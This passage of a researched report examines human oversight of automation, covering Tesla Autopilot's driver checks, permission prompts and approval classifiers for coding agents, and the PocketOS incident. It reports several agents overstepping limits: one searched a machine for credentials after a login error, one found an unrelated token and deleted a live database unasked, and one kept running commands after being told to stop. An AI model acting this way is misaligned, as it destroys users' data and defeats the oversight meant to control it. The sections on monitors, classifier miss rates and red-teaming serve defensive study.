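In more than half of the crashes, the driver could have seen the hazard for at least 5 seconds, longer than most take-overs took in the experiments. Yet in 82 percent of 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers often had enough time but did not notice the hazard. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Tesla traveling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was crossing the highway. According to NHTSA, an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

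The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's attention requirements, which before the recall relied heavily on detecting force on the steering wheel. A driver can satisfy such a sensor by resting a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere. The figures show that drivers could pass the attention check without paying attention, but not how often drivers fail to notice hazards in time, because they leave out every hazard that a driver did notice in time.

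NHTSA also faulted the design of Autopilot. If a driver tried to correct the steering, the system resisted and then turned its steering off, whereas rival systems let the driver steer and then resumed. In a subset of 55 crashes that followed an apparently accidental shutoff, 43 happened less than 5 seconds after the shutoff. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with few limits on the system's use.

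### The recall and the query into it

In December 2023, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla filed recall 23V838 for all its models with Autopilot, about two million cars in the United States. A recall need not involve a workshop visit, and Tesla sent the remedy as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the remedy's five parts.

| Problem | Tesla's change | Type |
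|---|---|---|
| Drivers turn off the steering without realizing it | An optional setting that also turns off cruise control, so that the car noticeably slows down | Design change, if the owner selects it |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs | Warning |
| Drivers stop paying attention right after turning it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Warning |
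| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutoffs | Penalty, ranked with procedures |
| Alerts are hard to see | Larger text, higher on the screen in two models | Warning |

Tesla could have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, as the UN regulation does for Level 3. That would have kept Autopilot off in situations like the Warrenton crash, but owners would have lost a feature they had paid for and used every day. Tesla left Autopilot available on those roads and asked drivers to be more attentive. The only part of the remedy that changed what the car did after a driver's mistake was off by default on recalled cars, and NHTSA's testers found they could change the setting while driving.

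Tesla agreed to the recall but did not agree with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). In its filing, Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla publishes crash rates per mile driven with and without Autopilot. NHTSA considers the data behind such rates incomplete, because Tesla's cars mostly report crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to American police.

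On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a query, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental shutoff of the steering. In tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA had also found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

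Twenty crashes among two million cars can't show whether the update helped, since nobody outside Tesla knew how many there would have been without it. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla in its letter for the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. It also asked why Tesla had released two other updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes from loss of grip and one to reduce collisions in turn lanes.

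Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, took the letter as proof that the recall had done little. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, he accused Tesla of attempting "the least possible remedy". The camera test supports him on one point, but 20 crashes can't establish his wider claim.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether the update made the cars safer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) gave Tesla until August 28, 2024, to answer the remaining questions in the query, and there is no known closing report. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026), from late April, lists five open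 federal investigations into Tesla but not the query. NHTSA may have closed it, or the list may be incomplete.

### Drivers who learn to satisfy the reminder

Attention reminders change how drivers behave. In a study reported in 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American car insurers, and researchers at MIT followed 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. The drivers covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received over 3,800 attention warnings. They typically responded within about 3 seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. The number of warnings that escalated because a driver had not responded fell by about 64 percent between the first week and the last.

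The researchers also watched what drivers were doing around each reminder. As drivers got used to the system, they became more likely to look away, take both hands off the wheel or do something else in the seconds before and after a reminder. They had learned how much inattention the system allowed and how to silence the reminders. A company that judged the reminders only by how quickly drivers answered would miss this and consider them a success. The group was small and the study did not measure crashes, but its results fit NHTSA's finding about drivers who crashed after passing Tesla's checks.

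IIHS still sees a use for reminders, but it wants cars to monitor both eyes and hands, escalate quickly through several kinds of alert, and slow down and lock the driver out of the system if she still doesn't respond. When it rated 14 partly automated systems in March 2024, it gave 11 of them its lowest grade and only one, from Lexus, an "acceptable". Monitoring a driver's eyes makes the check harder to satisfy by habit, but a camera can't detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it.

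Crash investigators have since found similar weaknesses in cars from another company, Ford. In a March 31, 2026, report on Ford's partial automation, NTSB (2026) lists alcohol-impaired driving, the limits of driver monitoring and flaws in how Ford had set up its system. It also criticizes the lack of federal guidelines for such systems and the lack of a federal requirement to record crash data from them.

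NHTSA is also examining whether Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving, warns drivers early enough when glare, fog or dust reduces what its cameras can see. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened an engineering analysis of whether the system can detect the reduced visibility and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and is at a stage that typically comes before a possible recall, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

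## Coding agents: permission prompts and what people approve

A coding agent's permission prompt is an approval gate, so the user has no fixed deadline, unlike the drivers in section 5. Yet users approve nearly every request, and many arrange for the agent to stop asking.

### How an agent asks for permission

A user gives the agent a task in ordinary words, such as fixing a failing test. The language model inside the agent proposes one step at a time, and the software around the model (the harness) checks each step against its rules. Some steps run immediately. For others, the harness shows a prompt, often with the raw command on a single line, and the user can allow the command once, allow it and similar ones from then on, or refuse. The model receives the result and proposes the next step, and a long session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

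Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before every file write and nearly every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), it reported 97 percent. Neither post explains why the share refused fell from 7 percent to 3. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands.

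Like a high override rate among doctors, a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most requests are safe. If 1 request in 100 should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of them.

### Ways around the prompts

Users who tire of the prompts can click "don't ask again", write an allow-rule that covers a family of commands, or start the agent in a mode without prompts. An allow-rule can be much broader than it looks. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files, send data to a stranger or run any other command.

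Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. Five percent allowed every shell command and another 43 percent had rules like the Python one, though Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent had either used the mode without prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode.

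OpenAI found similar habits among people using its agent, Codex, inside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with "python". They also found a settings file always allowing a command that starts another Codex session with no restrictions.

Some developers review their agents' code carefully but still approve the agents' actions without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review can miss the resulting harm, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace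 in the code.

Surveyed developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavy users may hear about more incidents, and the survey relies on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that warning reviewers will make them careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so software should not treat them as evidence that the user wants to allow the same action in future.

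### One dangerous command per tester

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which requests are dangerous, so Anthropic ran a study with planted ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behavior. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

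The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic also tested auto mode, a setting in which an automatic classifier decides whether an action may run, on the same commands. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
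| Person stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone, and raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. The commands the classifier missed therefore also seem to have been harder for people to recognize, which makes human review less useful as a second check.

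People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because people approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

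### How much the study proves

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the result in the post that announced auto mode as the default. It has not published the list of commands, so outsiders can't check how dangerous they looked or whether they happened to suit the classifier.

The testers also had little to lose. They were paid for the session and worked on code that was not their own, in an environment where a deleted folder would not affect them. A developer who sees a command aimed at her own database might react differently. On the other hand, people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, which would make the true rate even lower. The 95 percent margin of error is only about 2 percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is how closely paid testers resemble developers at work. Even if developers did three times as well, they would stop only about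 41 percent.

A catch rate also means little without a count of false alarms, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100 percent. The August post does not report false alarms for the study. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent.

The same March test suggests that the 89 percent is roughly right for the classifier. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9 to 30 percent. Later, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on those cases fell from 12 to 7 percent. These tests used different material, and a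 company with an interest in the outcome reported all of them, but in each one the classifier failed to block roughly 5 to 20 of every hundred dangerous actions.

In the 1,053-tester study, 116 dangerous commands, or 11 percent, got past the classifier. Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 such commands in a year. At the study's rates, people clicking through prompts would let about 86 through and the classifier about 11. That is a large improvement, but any one of those 11 could still delete a database that has no backup.

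### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode.

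These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the chance of harm in an ordinary one. If flagging worked differently in the two modes, the comparison between them would also be unreliable. Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will have more chances for serious harm, even if manual review is just as good. The figures agree with the experiment but add little independent support to it.

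Anthropic itself recommends what Kunsman does. At the end of the August post, it advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. In the March post, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully. This advice seems at odds with a study in which people caught one dangerous command in seven, but it makes sense if someone who deliberately checks a few important changes does much better than someone answering her fiftieth prompt. That is plausible, though the study didn't test that kind of review.

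### A sandbox that makes most prompts unnecessary

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, whatever command it runs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced one for Claude Code that uses features of the operating system. The agent can change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. These limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts. The user gets a prompt only when the agent tries to go outside the sandbox.

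Both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, an agent that has followed hidden instructions in a web page could send the user's passwords to an attacker. Without the file limit, it could alter system files and escape the sandbox.

In its own use, Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent. A cut of that size would take the reviewer in section 1 from 150 requests an hour to 24, and from 24 seconds for each request to 150. Anthropic gave no figure for harm prevented.

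In the hierarchy of controls, a sandbox removes some hazards, such as deletion of the home directory, but the agent can still delete everything in the project folder. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not the agent's own file tools or its connections to outside services, unless the user runs the whole program in a container or virtual machine. Any permitted network connection can also leak data the agent can read. Anthropic nevertheless argues that safety should rest on fixed limits like these and not just on prompts or the model's judgment, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

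A sandbox also needs upkeep, because tests, builds and downloads often require something outside it, and each new requirement means adding another setting. When a command fails inside the sandbox, many harnesses offer to rerun it outside, so the user has to answer permission prompts again.

### A classifier in place of the person

Auto mode changes who approves the agent's actions without changing the agent's abilities. As Anthropic describes the March version, harmless steps such as reading files run immediately, as do edits inside the project, which the user can later inspect and reverse through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, a language model that first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the first judgment is to block, the classifier reconsiders the action, reasoning at length before it decides.

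Adding the second look to the quick judgment cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5 percent to 0.4 percent, but raised the share of the 52 real overreaches missed from 6.6 percent to 17 percent. Anthropic accepted more risk in return for far fewer interruptions, as a hospital does when it tightens the criteria for its alerts.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In auto mode, Claude Code also ignores allow-rules as broad as the Python one, which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

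In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) but didn't say it could overwrite the project's shared history. A user reviewing the action herself would have one advantage over the classifier, because she knows what she meant by the request.

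The classifier can also fail when a command's effects aren't clear from the command itself. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because the user had requested those exact commands. One was a deployment tool that also overwrote source code, and the other was a database migration that also dropped three tables. An automatic approver that first ran each command in a sandbox and received a short report of its effects blocked both. This approver typically took about 3 seconds per decision.

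In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions make it the default on every plan. Most users will therefore never decide whether to give up manual approval, because they now get it only if they ask for it.

### How OpenAI's Codex does it

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's default sandbox, in which the agent can edit files and run commands in the project folder but has no network access. Codex must ask the user before doing anything beyond that. The folder that holds the project's version history is read-only, so an agent in the sandbox can't erase the record the user would need to restore earlier work. Users can make Codex ask more often or turn the prompts off, but the sandbox stays on unless they also choose full access.

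Since April 2026, users have been able to send these requests to a second AI agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same and only the approver changes. The reviewing agent sees the conversation, the results of earlier commands and the proposed action, but not the main agent's private reasoning. If the review breaks down or takes too long, the action doesn't run. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewing agent may still refuse it.

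Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 (93 percent) stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Users therefore faced 3 prompts instead of 720.

The reviewing agent caught 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached, close to the figures for Anthropic's classifier. But OpenAI's testers also misled it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees. When too many harmless actions need review, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox first instead of teaching the reviewing agent to approve them. OpenAI also requires the sandbox for its internal use of Codex and limits which network addresses the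 agent can reach.

### Reviewing the plan

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that people review plans more carefully.

Users probably do pay attention to plans. A plan is in plain language, it arrives once per task, and the user has to read at least some of it to dislike it. But she may reject it for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design or remembering something she forgot to ask for. To tell whether the 39 percent rejection rate reflects vigilance, one would need to know how many of the rejected plans were harmful and how many harmful plans users accepted. Anthropic reports neither figure, but it could find out by repeating its experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

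Reviewing a plan, however carefully, can't catch what the agent improvises later. In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer for other credentials. No plan would have included that step, because the agent didn't expect the error. Plan review works well for settling what the user wants, but a sandbox or classifier is still needed for what the agent does afterward.

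### What went wrong in 290 reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. (In programmers' slang, an agent in "YOLO mode" runs without permission prompts.) The reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. In one incident, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

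Where the outcome was known, 40 percent of the incidents and attacks caused damage that nobody could fully repair. Another 31 percent were easy to undo, and 29 percent took substantial work to undo. In 68 percent of the cases with a known reaction, the agent continued as though nothing had gone wrong.

The researchers found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user saw a prompt that didn't make the effect clear (a few reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run. Failures of the harness, such as a filter that blocked one way of deleting a file but not another, contributed to 218 reports.

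Reports like these can't show how often agents do damage or how often a prompt prevented it, since few people post about damage that was avoided. They do show how prompts fail. Missing prompts were involved more than twice as often as uninformative ones, and making prompts clearer doesn't help users who have turned them off.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which holds every change to the user's files in a staging area until the user accepts it. The agent runs commands without asking, gets a list of the files each command changed, and can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. The user reviews the remaining changes together at the end. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file and refuses access if no answer comes.

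In tests on 11 tasks where a routine command secretly did damage, Claude Code, using YoloFS, noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as normal, but the user could still restore the originals. On 112 ordinary tasks, YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with about the same success. The tests used tiny projects that YoloFS's builders designed, and a script answered the prompts instead of a person. YoloFS protects only files on the user's computer, not a database at a cloud provider.

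### The case for helping the reviewer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an agent wears down the attention and skill the job requires. They reject the idea that machines can safely take over oversight as agents improve, and say companies should take the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities.

Many of the proposals deliberately make approval harder. A reviewer might have to record her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind. Other proposals call for enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and no productivity targets that reward quick approval. Interfaces would group related changes so that reviewers can judge them together. Companies would also plant known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying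 attention, as Anthropic did with its testers.

Mitchell and colleagues draw mainly on older research on automation and on studies of people who rely on AI for other work. They cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described the "irony of automation", in which the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. They also cite findings of lost skill and weaker critical thinking, including a study that measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this research tests whether their proposals, some of which they call new, help people catch dangerous commands. They concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

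More direct figures support automatic checks, but most come from companies that sell them. Anthropic's figures suggest that breaks and rotation would help little. Even if these measures kept every reviewer as fresh as she was early in a session, people in the study would have stopped about 179 of the 1,053 dangerous commands instead of 143, while the classifier stopped 937. Friction and better displays, which the testers did not have, might do more, because they could raise the share of dangerous commands that even fresh reviewers stop.

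Some indirect evidence suggests that better displays would help reviewers. The approver in *Shall We Approve?* and the agent in YoloFS both made better decisions once they could see what a command had changed. But both were AI systems, and a tired person might skip a list of changed files as readily as a command. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone, which would at least tell reviewers which requests deserve their time.

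The two sides disagree less about design than their papers' titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also want firm limits on what agents may do without approval, and automatic checks for anything that doesn't need human judgment, but they object to relying on better tools alone. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom. In more than half of the answers, developers wanted agents that were bounded, observable or reversible, which both sides could accept.

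Mitchell and colleagues and Anthropic differ more over the few decisions that still reach a person. At OpenAI's rate of 3 questions in 10,000 actions, a user has no reason to develop approval fatigue, but she may have lost track of the work by the time a question arrives. Mitchell and colleagues expect her to answer badly unless someone has helped her maintain her skills and attention. Anthropic, in its advice on live infrastructure, assumes that she can still judge well when it matters. Neither has measured how people answer a rare question about a dangerous action in their own project.

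## The PocketOS deletion: nine seconds, then a 48-hour delay

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent sent its command straight to the company's hosting provider, Railway, whose servers carried it out at once. Within days, Railway changed its system so that the same command takes 48 hours to become final.

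### What the agent did

Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X the next day. His company used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for tests. When it found that login details didn't match, it set out to fix the problem, without asking, by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database.

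To do this, the agent needed an access token, a kind of password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single command, volumeDelete, to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The volume held the production database, the one customers were using. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

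The backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental businesses no longer had a record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

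On April 27, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) in Tom's Hardware. The outlet had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that the API carried out the agent's request as it would any valid request. He doesn't say how long the deletion took, so the nine-second figure comes from Crane alone. Crane's and Railway's accounts also differ on the points below.

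| | The founder, on April 25 | The hosting company, some days later |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every token has full power, and none can be limited by operation, environment or resource | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process did not make the choice obvious |
| The backups | Deleted along with the volume | They only looked unavailable in the dashboard, and the company also keeps disaster backups at another site |
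| The data | Three months missing, with no answer about recovery | All recovered |

The third row reflects what happened between the two posts. Crane had good reason for his belief about the backups, because *Backups*, a page in Railway's documentation, lists as a known limitation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

Both men are partly right about the token. Railway's *Public API* describes project tokens that work in only one environment, and one limited to staging could not have touched the production volume. But Crane's token was for managing domains, presumably those of the live service, and a token limited to production could still have deleted the production database. He needed a token that could only change domains. In August 2026 Railway still had no read-only tokens, according to a reply to dimau in the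 Railway support forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*.

Some critics blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. The distinction makes little difference for safety, since an agent that can read a password in a file can use it. The agent in Anthropic's incident log, described in section 6, also began searching for other credentials after a login error.

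### Nine seconds for a reviewer

Crane does not mention whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, or whether anyone was watching. Suppose a developer was watching, and an alarm made her notice the command the moment it appeared. At the speeds in section 1's invented example, she would need 35 seconds to understand it, decide and act, which is 26 seconds too long. She may have had less than nine seconds, because the deletion could have become irreversible before the command finished.

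She would probably also need more than 25 seconds to understand this command, which identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. To see the danger, she would have to know that the string referred to the production database, that a token made for domains could delete it, and that the backups were at risk as well. Crane himself had not known what the token could do. Even with better wording, she could hardly have learned all this in nine seconds.

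### Instructions the agent did not follow

The agent had been given written rules, but they did not prevent the deletion. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the model listed the rules it had broken, including one against guessing and one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. It also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of what led to the action, because the model composed it afterward in answer to a question. But Crane reports that the listed rules matched Cursor's documented instructions and those of his own project.

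One of the quoted rules covered only commands to Git, a program that records versions of files, so it did not literally forbid deleting a volume. This makes the case against written instructions a little weaker than Crane suggests. He also cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands anyway. Crane says a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug.

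An instruction can also fail because the agent doesn't recognize that it applies. A rule to protect production data won't stop an agent that mistakes the production volume for a disposable test copy. Yet four months after the PocketOS deletion, the reply to dimau recommended custom instructions telling the agent to ask before any destructive action.

### Whether a confirmation step would have worked

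Crane complained that the API had deleted the volume without any confirmation, not even a request to type DELETE. But the agent made the API call, so it would also have answered the request. Railway's documentation for its command-line tool lists a "--yes" option that skips confirmation, and an agent can add it as easily as a person can. Having to type the volume's name would hardly have been harder for the agent, because an agent with full access can look the name up.

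A more informative reply from the API might have stopped this agent. If the model's own account of its mistaken guess is right, a reply stating that the volume held production data would have corrected that guess. In the YoloFS tests, the agent reversed most of the hidden damage once it had a list of the files it had changed. But such a reply would still be only a warning, and the agent could have deleted the volume anyway.

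Crane proposes a stronger check than an ordinary confirmation box, one that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message or email to a person. That would be an approval gate with a safe default, but it works only if the agent cannot access the mailbox or phone. The command-line tool also accepts a two-factor code, a one-time number that usually comes from a separate device. If a developer kept the key that generates those codes on the same machine, an agent might find it just as this one found the token.

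The person who receives the message also has to decide correctly. If the message showed only the volume's code, a developer who knew that the agent was working in staging could easily approve the deletion, especially one with approval fatigue. A useful message would name the environment and show that a live service was using the volume.

A person can confirm the wrong deletion even when no agent is involved. antjanlaban's *Postgres volume lost* (2026), on Railway's forum, describes a loss on April 13, eleven days before the one at PocketOS. The customer had two volumes attached at the same place, which kept the database from starting. They tried to fix the conflict by deleting one with the same API command later used at PocketOS, but deleted the one that held the production data. Because the customer meant to delete a volume, they would probably have answered yes to an "Are you sure?" prompt.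 Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* already stated that the command would permanently delete the volume and all its data.

A Railway employee replied to antjanlaban that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. It is unclear why Railway could recover the data for PocketOS but offered this customer no recovery in the thread, and customers can't plan around a backup that the host may not be able to restore.

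### What Railway changed

Railway's *Changelog #0288*, from May 1, 2026, announced that deletions through the API would get the same 48-hour delay as those in the dashboard. A deletion now works like this:

1. A person or program sends the command, and Railway reports success.
2. Railway keeps the data but schedules the volume for permanent deletion in 48 hours.
3. It emails a restoration link to the administrators of the workspace.
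4. If one of them uses the link, Railway cancels the deletion and returns the volume to its original state.
5. If nobody does, Railway deletes the volume for good.

Railway also delays deleting the volume's backups, according to Abdelwahab. Before the change, the API command had made them look unavailable along with the volume.

If Crane's nine seconds count as the old review window, the new 48-hour window is about 19,000 times as long. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. With the delay, he would still have had at least 47 hours and 50 minutes to restore the volume, and he could have done it from an email instead of waiting for Railway to investigate. His customers would still have lost service until he restored it.

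The delay is a form of hazard removal, but it is also a long veto window, because the data is still deleted if nobody responds within 48 hours.

This design, often called soft deletion, is common but not universal. NetApp, a storage company, keeps many deleted volumes in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours by default. Akamai, another host, states in its API documentation, *Delete a volume*, that the action cannot be undone.

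Railway has a stricter option for some other changes, which its dashboard can hold in a batch until somebody reviews and deploys them. Nothing takes effect while the reviewer is away, but harmless changes are delayed as long as dangerous ones. Soft deletion delays only the permanent loss, so the agent can keep working.

That delay can still cause problems. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes a customer who couldn't reinstall a service because the deleted volume still counted toward the account's storage limit. The reply was that customers couldn't force the deletion early.

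### What a delay cannot undo

Soft deletion works because Railway can keep the data while treating the volume as deleted. But once an agent has sent customer records to a stranger, the company can't undo the disclosure. Other sent messages are just as hard to take back, and getting a payment refunded may depend on whoever received it. A company can hold messages and payments before they leave, though this slows legitimate ones. Section 9 discusses which actions are worth delaying.

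The 48-hour delay also applies only to deleting a volume. An agent that logs in to the database and empties its tables leaves the volume in place, so there is no pending deletion to cancel. Recovery then depends on the backups, which Railway can restore only into the same project and environment.

The delay also helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. At PocketOS the loss was obvious because a business was using the database. If a rarely used archive were deleted on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours would end on Sunday afternoon, before anyone returned to work. The restoration email is also a warning, and an administrator may not read it over a weekend.

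Railway's other signals are easy to misread. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported sending a deletion command several times because it returned "deleted" while the volume stayed on the list. The message did not mention the 48-hour delay. A volume not attached to any service doesn't appear in the dashboard, so a user could not see or cancel its deletion there.

A person who notices a deletion in time can still fail to restore the data. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a customer accidentally deleted a development database in July and noticed within the 48-hour delay. The customer tried to reattach the volume to a service instead of using the emailed link, which was the correct method. The volume remained inaccessible, and the data was lost.

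In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, another customer, egartei5, did get a production database running again by reattaching its volume. But the deletion was still scheduled and would have destroyed the working database on August 12 unless an administrator used the link. A company that relies on delayed deletion should therefore practice restoring data before it has to, as nuclear plants rehearse manual actions.

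### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

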